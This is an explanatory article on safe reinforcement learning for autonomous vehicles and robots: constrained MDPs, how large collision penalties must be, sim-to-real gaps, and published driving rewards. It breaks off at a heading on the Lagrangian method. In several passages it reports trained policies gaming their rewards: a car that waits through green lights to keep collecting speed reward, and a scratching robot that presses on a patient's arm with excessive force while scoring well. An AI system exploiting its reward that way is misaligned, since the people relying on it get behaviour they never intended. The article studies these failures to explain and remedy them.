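# Why reinforcement-learning policies trained without constraints can be unsafe to deploy on real autonomous systems

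## Reinforcement learning, simulation and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use the method to train controllers for robots, drones and cars, mostly in simulators. A controller that scores well in a simulator can still be unsafe on a real vehicle, and researchers disagree about how much of this problem comes from the way the score treats safety. In *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023) maintain that these algorithms cannot be deployed directly on real autonomous systems without taking safety constraints into account.

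### A delivery vehicle as a decision problem

Suppose a small delivery vehicle has to drive down a street to a customer's door, past a row of parked cars and a pedestrian. Time runs in short steps, say five per second. The *state* $s_t$ is everything at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including the vehicle's position, heading and speed, the positions of the parked cars, and the pedestrian's position and movement. The *action* $a_t$ is the command to the steering and the motor. The *policy* $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps states to actions, and training adjusts it. A real vehicle never has the full state, so its policy has to work from camera images and laser distance readings, which miss a pedestrian standing behind a van.

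The *reward* $r_t$ is the number the vehicle receives at each step under a formula that the designer wrote. Suppose it is +10 on arrival and −0.1 for every step on the way, so that dawdling costs something. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over an episode, meaning one complete trip. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks rewards that lie further off: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give the standard goal of training, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

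$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the trips the policy might produce, which vary because the pedestrian does not always walk the same way. Anything the designer cares about has to be included in $r_t$. Under the reward just described, hitting the pedestrian counts against the policy only if it stops the vehicle from arriving.

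### Adding a limit

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a second number at each step, the *cost* $c_t$, and keeps it apart from the reward. (A Markov decision process is the same set-up without the cost; "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state.) For the delivery vehicle the cost could be 1 for every step within half a metre of a car or a person, and 0 otherwise. The designer also picks a limit $d$. In the notation of *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), lightly simplified, the problem becomes:

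$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

The constraint rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds $d$, however fast it delivers, and the solution is the remaining policy with the highest expected reward. The designer no longer has to decide how many seconds of delay one close pass is worth.

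A safety limit changes which policy is best only on some streets. Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it achieves a higher return than the best policy within the limit, which means it must break the limit. On a wide street where the quickest path already keeps a metre from everybody, no tempting policy exists, and maximising return alone finds a safe policy. If the quickest path passes within a metre of a pedestrian, maximising return alone will find that path.

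A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so it can allow rare but severe violations. If $d$ is 5 steps per trip and costs are not discounted, a policy that spends no steps beside a pedestrian on 95 trips and 100 steps on each of the next five meets the limit exactly. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, lists stricter constraints, including a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode, a cap on the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR), and a separate cap at every state.

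A cost limit can also be set on the wrong scale. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* points out that the limit must be on the same scale as the summed cost, but many tasks state it as an undiscounted total per episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step of passing too close, 100 steps into the trip, adds only 0.37 to the discounted sum instead of 1, so a designer who wants to allow five such steps per trip and sets the limit to 5 has set a looser limit than intended. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both return and cost under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know, so meeting the limit in a simulator does not guarantee meeting it on the real system.

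### Why training happens in simulation

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which takes many attempts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained several networks, with different rewards, to make one kind of turn at an unsigned intersection. Each network needed 20,000 simulated attempts. With roughly twenty seconds allowed per attempt, that is up to 111 hours of driving per network.

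The early trials are also the worst, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of training and could strike someone nearby. A penalty for collisions does not help at that stage, because the learner finds out about the penalty by colliding. If the delivery vehicle were trained on a street, it would hit pedestrians before it learned to avoid them.

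A simulator removes both problems. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible in a physical test. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world eventually because people are hard to simulate, but in the 2025 survey, several years later, simulation is still central to robot learning.

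### Three separate dangers

Arguments about "unsafe reinforcement learning" often run together three things that call for different remedies.

One risk is that a system causes harm while it is learning, for example when a robot arm flails. Training in simulation almost completely removes this risk. Adding a constraint may not, because the usual constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits only the finished policy. Xu and colleagues call limiting only the finished policy "safe deployment" and distinguish it from "safe exploration", where every intermediate policy must also respect the limit.

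A finished policy can also be risky even in the simulator where it learned. For example, a vehicle might pass 20 centimetres from a pedestrian because the reward made that worthwhile. A more accurate simulator would produce the same policy, since the physics is not at fault. Any remedy would have to change the reward or add a constraint.

A policy that works in simulation can still fail on hardware because the simulator differs from the real world, a difference called the *sim-to-real gap*. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators assume actions take effect at once, whereas real motors need time to respond. Aljalbout and colleagues add friction, sensor noise, wear and battery voltage, which drops under load so that the wheels get less torque than they did in simulation. Simulated pedestrians also tend to follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, and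 a policy can come to depend on those reactions. Training makes these mismatches more harmful than ordinary modelling errors, because a search for high return also finds the places where the simulator is wrong in the vehicle's favour.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference between what one policy earns in each:

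$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

where $J$ is expected return. A simulator need not be perfect for this number to be small; it is enough that the policy tolerates the differences. But the number counts return and not safety. A policy that crowds pedestrians just as often on the street as in the simulator can have a performance gap of zero, so a report of successful transfer does not show that the policy was safe to begin with. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related trap, the "objective gap", where the simulator's test of success credits something that would not count as success in reality. Its example is a part that a robot inserts to the right depth but that would not hold in a real fixture.

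### Whether a penalty is enough

Designers who train a policy without constraints have rarely ignored collisions. According to *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), it is common practice in reinforcement learning to penalize the reward when the system fails. In driving, the natural choice is a collision penalty. The dispute is over whether such a penalty is enough to make the policy safe.

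In a hypothetical example, the delivery vehicle can squeeze past the pedestrian and arrive in 40 steps, or go round and arrive in 60. With +10 for arrival, −0.1 per step and no discounting, squeezing past without a collision returns 6 and the detour returns 4. If squeezing past causes a collision on 1 trip in 100, at step 20, with a penalty of 10, its expected return is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 12 = 5.82. Training will therefore produce a policy that squeezes past despite the penalty. The penalty must exceed 192 for the detour to have the higher expected return, or 1,992 if the collision risk is 1 in 1,000. To pick the right penalty, the designer would need to know the collision risk and the time saved on every street before training starts.

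The case for constraints starts from the difficulty of choosing a penalty for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary training fixes the fine in advance and accepts whatever collision rate results, while constrained training fixes an acceptable rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues argue that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training, and that too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour while too large a one may leave the vehicle unable to learn anything. In *Position*, which is about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) add that constraints help with accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising the limit $d$ visibly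 changes a stated promise.

There is also a mathematical objection to using a fixed penalty. Suppose the limit is one collision in 1,000 trips. The best policy within it is to squeeze past on one trip in ten and go round on the other nine, but no fixed penalty singles that policy out. If the penalty is below 192, the vehicle should always squeeze past; if it is above 192, the vehicle should always go round; and at exactly 192, every mixture of the two scores the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general argument, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be written with a single reward that stays fixed over time. How much this matters on a street is less clear. Few people would want a delivery vehicle that decides at random whether to brush past someone, and the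 2020 post itself acknowledges that randomised behaviour is hard to defend in autonomous driving.

A rival view is that the penalty for failure was too small. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for a system whose current state and action fully determine its next state, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and makes it the best of the safe controllers. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed a purpose-built constrained algorithm. However, the proof applies to optimal controllers, and training produces approximate ones. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that an arbitrarily large one may impair exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar guarantee, but computing the safe optimal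 policy requires knowing the system's dynamics.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, go further and say that designers should look for a better reward instead of adding a cost, because a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward and constrained methods often run with generous limits. They derive a penalty from the range of the rewards, the longest time the task can take ($D$) and the degree to which actions affect safety ($C$):

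$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

For the two-route street, with $D = 60$ and $C = 0.01$, this comes to about −60,600, several hundred times what these rewards require, because the formula has to cover every reward in the range. Their working algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest returns the learner has predicted so far, instead of computing $D$ and $C$, and they report that it outperformed constrained methods in simulated navigation. They appeal to the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, treats this hypothesis as true only under certain conditions, which it sets out to specify.

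Much of the disagreement over penalties and constraints depends on what the designer wants. A large penalty suits a rule such as "Never hit anyone, if it can be avoided". "Spend no more than two seconds per trip within half a metre of a person" sets a numerical limit, which a penalty matches only by luck or through repeated runs. Neither approach corrects for measuring the wrong thing. If the cost counts distance and ignores speed, passing a pedestrian at full speed with 60 centimetres to spare adds nothing to the cost. Ray and colleagues report the criticism of their own proposal that constraints may only move the specification problem somewhere else. They answer that a rule such as "do not strike a human" at least carries over from one task to the next.

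### The eight cases

Theory does not settle the question, so the evidence has to come from particular systems. The eight cases below cover published reward functions, policies used only in simulation, and robots, drones and cars. Each case illustrates one of the three dangers or tests a remedy, and some are included because a policy without a formal constraint performed well. The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such policies fail.

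Four questions apply to each:

- What did the designers reward?
- What limited the policy? It could be a penalty, a separate cost, a runtime filter (software outside the policy that replaces unsafe actions), a closed course or a person with a brake pedal.
- Where did they test it? A result from the training simulator bears on the objective and says little about hardware.
- What did they measure? A collision count can stay at zero while the vehicle passes people at 20 centimetres.

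## Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

A collision penalty works only if it is large enough, and published driving papers show how large designers have made it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies, and closely examined ten of them, all published between 2017 and 2020. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details. The survey is too old to show how designers write rewards today, but its calculations still work on any reward whose formula is public.

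### The preference test

The simplest check of a driving reward compares the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that all stakeholders would prefer a parked car to a certain crash, so a sound reward should give the parked car the higher return. The check can be done without training a policy, using only the reward formula and some assumptions about the length and speed of the trip.

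The comparison can be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine give crashing a higher return than staying parked. The table lists the returns that Knox and colleagues calculated, with one correction explained below. Each designer chose a different scale, so the returns can be compared only within a row.

| Task and year of the paper | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
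|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Vision-based town driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| End-to-end town driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
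| Intersection with blocked views (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The 2017 reward comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many later researchers adopted. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the vehicle is entirely in the oncoming lane, and 0.00002 points for a crash that does the maximum damage. A vehicle that drives 500 metres and then crashes in the oncoming lane at 60 km/h scores about 501 points.

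Knox and colleagues exempt the racing-game paper from real-world safety standards because nobody gets hurt in the game. Excluding that paper, six of eight rewards rank a crash above staying parked.

Some of their assumptions favour the crash. When a paper did not give the trip length, they usually assumed 1 km, and they assumed fast, faultless driving until the moment of impact. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. These assumptions don't matter much because the margins are so wide. Under the roundabout reward, a vehicle at 5 metres per second earns 49 points per second, so it makes up the 11-point penalty for crashing and leaving its lane in less than a quarter of a second. Discounting would make a late crash count for even less.

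### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still tolerate far too many crashes, because a vehicle that sets off only runs a risk of one. Knox and colleagues therefore add a third trip, which arrives safely, and look for the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If $G$ is the return of a trip and $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, that point satisfies

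$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

This is the *indifference point*. Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if trips succeed more often than $p$, and a lower one if they succeed less often. The seven rewards that fail the preference test have no such point, because under them driving beats parking even when every trip ends in a crash.

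To turn $p$ into a distance, count the trips per crash. Each crash comes with $p/(1-p)$ successful trips of full length $L$, and the trip that crashed covered half of $L$:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

In the intersection paper by Isele and others, the reward is −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. With the returns in the table, $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.835$, or about five successful turns for each crash. The turn is about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the vehicle covers more than 0.11 km per collision.

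The strictest of the nine belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for this paper. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the $p$ of 0.9617 that they report.)

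For comparison, the survey plots police-reported collisions among American drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, and the survey multiplies their rate by 37 to estimate how often they would crash while legally drunk. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. A policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes.

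The comparison is rough because police reports leave out minor bumps that a simulator counts, and 20 metres of left turn are more dangerous than 20 metres of average road. Measuring crashes per turn instead of per kilometre removes the second problem, and the crash rate acceptable under the intersection reward is then about one in six attempts. A 2,000-fold difference would also remain large after correcting for considerable error.

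An invented example shows how these numbers are calculated. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre, deducts 20 points for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. On a 10 km trip, arriving earns 10 points and crashing halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is $p = 15/25 = 0.6$. That is 1.5 successful trips per crash, or (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km per collision. Driving has the higher expected reward whenever crashes are rarer than one per 20 km.

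It is no accident that a penalty of 20 gives 20 km. With $w$ points per kilometre, a crash penalty of $C$ and zero for idling, the trip length cancels out:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{C - wL/2}{wL} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L = \frac{C}{w}$$

So the crash penalty has to equal the reward for driving the distance the designer wants between crashes, such as 500,000 km. The 2017 CARLA reward gives 1,000 points per kilometre, so matching even the drunk teenager's crash rate would require a penalty of about 2 million points, but the actual penalty was about 2 points. If the reward also subtracts points for standing still, as the roundabout reward does, the penalty has to be even larger.

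Unlike this calculation, the preference test depends on trip length. In the invented example, a crash halfway outranks parking on any trip longer than 40 km, because the vehicle collects more than 20 points before it crashes. A reward can therefore fail the test on a long route even if it passed on the short routes where its designer tested it.

### Shaping, omissions and tuning

The survey lists eight sanity checks. Four detect definite faults: the two comparisons above, and the checks for unsafe reward shaping and for loopholes that a trained policy has found. The other four detect warning signs: missing attributes, attributes that count the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

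*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, on top of rewards for the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this and think another two arguably did. Designers rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other cars, and penalised drifting from the lane centre, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Shaping speeds up learning because a policy that acts almost at random rarely reaches the destination, and so rarely receives the reward for arriving. But shaping can encourage the wrong behaviour in particular situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

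Some forms of shaping are proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, but none of the eight offered this guarantee or separated the shaping rewards from the true objective. In one of them, the racing-game paper, the designers noticed that their cars took poor racing lines because the reward favored the middle of the track.

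In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular CARLA driving policy, with its original reward, which the vehicle receives for matching a desired speed computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

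Knox and colleagues found no blatant loophole of this kind in the papers they reviewed. They suspected that designers had already removed the obvious ones by trial and error.

A *missing attribute* is an outcome that the reward does not count. Knox and colleagues give the example of passenger comfort, since a reward for progress alone permits violent acceleration. Clearance can also be missing. If the reward penalises only contact, passing a cyclist at 20 centimetres earns as much as passing at two metres. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards score a near-collision the same as a safe pass. Adding attributes can also cause problems. They point out that two of the papers in their review penalise hard braking for comfort, which may conflict with safety when the car ahead stops suddenly.

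The penalties are probably so small mainly because designers set them by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the policy drove acceptably. A low collision penalty helps at that stage because it keeps a policy that still drives badly from learning to stay parked. The resulting weights suit one learning algorithm, one set of scenarios and one length of training run. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than the policies they tuned on, and nobody checks what the reward encourages in a more capable policy.

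Language models now do some of this tuning. A model writes the reward as code, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots, not cars. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The trained policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward, so the problem was the benchmark's reward rather than the training.

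Only two people, both authors, did the rating, and this part of the work is preliminary. It still suggests a weakness in any tuning that relies on watching the result, because contact force and a half-metre shortfall in clearance at speed are both hard to see on video.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from driving?

A crash penalty equal to the reward for hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving may teach the vehicle to stay parked. Early in training it crashes constantly, and if each crash cancels a lifetime of rewards, parking is the best option it knows. *DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Among its baseline policies with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, one settled at almost zero speed. Another baseline, which was rewarded for driving but had large safety penalties, drove comfortably but too cautiously. The collision-only reward is an extreme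 case, though. It gives no reward for moving, so a parked car has the highest possible return whatever the size of the penalty.

Knox and colleagues reply that a crash penalty suited to an untrained policy is too small for a trained one. A given penalty discourages driving less when the policy crashes less often, so the penalty would have to rise as the policy improves. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on a real road, starting training with a much smaller one, and gradually raising it to the true value, so that training ends with the objective the designer intended. Starting from a good policy would also help. They did not test either idea and list a demonstration as future work.

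Other designers reward the vehicle for moving or penalise it for stopping needlessly. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a penalty for unnecessary stops, equal in size to the reward for a correct stop. The stopping penalty may prevent freezing, but designers have to define "unnecessary", and a definition that misses a half-hidden pedestrian would penalise the vehicle for being careful.

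CaRL, a policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained with a reward they designed, is harder to reconcile with Knox's argument. The reward gives 1 point for each per cent of the route completed. Lesser infractions such as speeding multiply the points being earned at that moment by a factor below 1. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. They kept this penalty small so that, early in training, the vehicle would not score worse by starting to drive than by staying parked. The reward clearly fails Knox's test, because a crash halfway along the route returns about 49 points and staying parked returns 0.

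Yet the trained policy crashed much less than its predecessors. On a CARLA benchmark with 5 to 21 staged near-crash situations per route, its collision rate was 0.01 with pedestrians and 0.36 with vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. Part of the gain must come from scale, since CaRL trained on 30 times as much data, but the effect of scaling up depended on the reward. When Jaeger and colleagues had each update average over four times as many samples, which makes large training runs practical, the score under Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 because the vehicle stopped driving on many routes. A stationary car in its lane still collected points for position and heading, so these shaping terms, rather than a heavy collision penalty, led the vehicle to stand still. Under the new reward, the score rose from 21 to 38.

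CaRL's result limits what one can infer from the preference test, though it does not refute it. The test compares driving with parking, but a policy that can already drive mostly chooses between careful and careless driving. Under CaRL's reward, such a policy has good reason to be careful. A crash halfway forfeits the remaining 50 points, while going slowly loses little reward because only the discount factor favors hurrying. But the reward has no point at which the vehicle should refuse to set out, even in fog or with a failing sensor. CaRL never faced that choice because the simulator gave it the exact positions of everything around it, and Jaeger and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for future work.

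### Penalising the run-up to a crash

A penalty given only at impact doesn't reflect how the car drove in the seconds before. A car that brakes late and stops just short of a collision receives the same reward as one that slowed down early. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner's review describes ways to address this, such as penalising near-misses, short distances or a low *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. They consider time to collision the best of the simple measures, because a low value nearly always means that someone has to react at once, whereas a small gap between two slow cars may be harmless. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists time-to-collision penalties among the reward terms now in use.

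*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt. It starts from a case that Knox and colleagues' analysis suggests, in which the vehicle cannot get past an obstacle blocking the road. A human driver would wait, but a policy that loses points for every moment of delay may score higher by driving into the obstacle. Under the roundabout reward in the table, ten seconds of waiting loses as many points as a collision.

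Their reward removes the penalty for running out of time and ranks the remaining objectives. Arriving, crashing and leaving the road end the episode and carry a weight of 50. The crash penalty rises with impact speed, up to twice its minimum, which rewards braking even when a crash is unavoidable. Progress and risk come next with equal weight. Driving style counts a quarter as much as progress, and comfort a sixteenth.

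The risk term surrounds each nearby vehicle or obstacle with an elliptical penalty field:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{\left(1 + g_x^{\,m} + g_y^{\,n}\right)^{4}}$$

Here $g_x$ is the free space ahead, measured from the point where the two bodies would touch and divided by the designer's desired clearance, and $g_y$ is the same ratio to the side. The exponents $m$ and $n$ set how much each direction matters, since two cars in line need room ahead while two cars passing each other need room to the side. The penalty is 1 at contact, about 0.06 at the edge of the desired clearance, and close to zero further out.

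Abouelazm and colleagues compute this field twice. One version uses fixed clearances of 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the side. The other adapts to speed, with formulas from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published method for working out minimum safe distances in the worst case. Behind another vehicle, the desired clearance is

$$r_x = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

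This assumes the policy's vehicle, at speed $v$, accelerates at $a$ for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently, at $b_{\min}$, while the leading vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. With the paper's values ($\rho$ = 0.3 s, $a$ = 6 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s²), a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle should keep about 5.7 metres clear at 4 m/s and about 9.7 metres at 6 m/s. For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on time to collision replaces the speed-dependent field. It starts at 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

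They tested the reward in CARLA, at three intersections that had no traffic lights and that the policy had not seen in training. The table compares policies trained without and with the risk term, at three traffic densities, where 1.0 is the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
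| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. This figure matches the average drop in percentage points; relative to the earlier rates, collisions fell by about 42%. Average speed hardly changed, so the policy did not reduce collisions simply by driving more slowly.

The vehicle also began to leave the road, which it had almost never done before. In the densest traffic, the increase in road departures offset more than half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but on a real street there may be people on the pavement beside the road. A weaker penalty does not explain the change, because leaving the road was penalised at least as heavily as any collision. More likely, the field around other vehicles led the policy to steer away from them, and there was no similar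 field along the kerb to keep it on the road. The experiment supports penalising the run-up to a crash as a way to get fewer crashes from the same training, but even the improved policy crashed on about one trip in five in the lightest traffic tested, which is far too often for a public road.

### Rewards written since the survey

Nobody appears to have repeated Knox's calculations on a comparable set of newer papers. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from Knox's manual checks. The calculations are easy to apply to single papers, though, and some recent rewards do no better on them than the old ones.

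*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms count and staying parked scores zero, a policy that arrives twice for every five crashes into vehicles scores the same as one that never moves. For crashes into pedestrians or cyclists, it needs three arrivals for every five. The additional reward for progress lets a policy crash even more often and still break even. A separate safety mechanism could still make the vehicle more careful than the reward alone would.

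*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a vehicle 1 point for reaching its goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision, and continues the episode after a crash. A vehicle that hits one car and still reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than it would by staying parked. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 to produce a varied set of simulated drivers.

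*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision anywhere in a stretch replaces all the reward from that stretch with −5 and removes any credit for what might follow. This corrects the main flaw in the summed rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, which let progress just before an impact offset the penalty for crashing. The reward also falls as time to collision shortens.

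Other researchers have turned the preference test into a measurement. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests methods for scoring driving on 862 pairs of trajectories, each with a human-verified label for the better one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a reward's ranking of trips, or of distributions of trips, agrees with a person's. Including distributions matters for safety because a person could then state a preference between staying parked and a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips. The paper warns that stated preferences could mislead the designer if they do not reflect the person's real beliefs.

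## A simulated car trained with and without a cost for moving near obstacles

Angulo and colleagues tested how adding a separate cost for moving close to obstacles changes the way a simulated car drives. They trained one car on a reward that penalises collisions but ignores clearance, and another on the same reward with a limit on the cost. Their report is only a short conference abstract, but the experiment isolates the effect of the constraint better than most because the task, the reward and the basic algorithm stay the same.

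### The car and its reward

The car drives on a flat plane among rectangular obstacles that never move. It follows the kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position of the rear axle, $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ is the speed, $L$ is the distance between the axles, and $\phi$ is the steering angle. The car cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot, so it has to start steering around an obstacle well before reaching it.

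The actions, reward and training tasks come from earlier work by the same group. In *Policy Optimization to Learn Adaptive Motion Primitives in Path Planning*, Angulo, Panov and Yakovlev (2022) trained a policy to drive a car through simulated parking lots. The policy controls the acceleration and how fast the steering angle changes, and the car can reach 4 m/s. A lidar takes 39 laser distance readings around the car, with a range of up to 20 metres. Each goal is 15 to 30 metres from the start, and the car has to arrive within 30 centimetres of it and within 10 degrees of the right heading.

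The reward gives 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 8 for a collision and 0.1 for every time step. Smaller terms penalise reversing, moving away from the goal, and exceeding the speed or steering limits. The "unconstrained" car was therefore penalised for collisions, but it got no reward for keeping its distance from obstacles. A car that crashes just before the goal scores 28 points less than one that arrives, and a shortcut that saves ten steps gains 1 point. Ignoring discounting, that shortcut increases the expected reward as long as it raises the risk of a collision by less than about 3.6 percentage points.

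Both cars learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. The car drives a batch of trips with its current policy, and a second network predicts the expected return from each state. PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how much one batch can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

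For the second car, Angulo and colleagues added this cost:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} v_t & \text{if an obstacle is within 0.5 m} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their aim was to let the car move close to obstacles as long as it did so at a tolerable speed.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the weight

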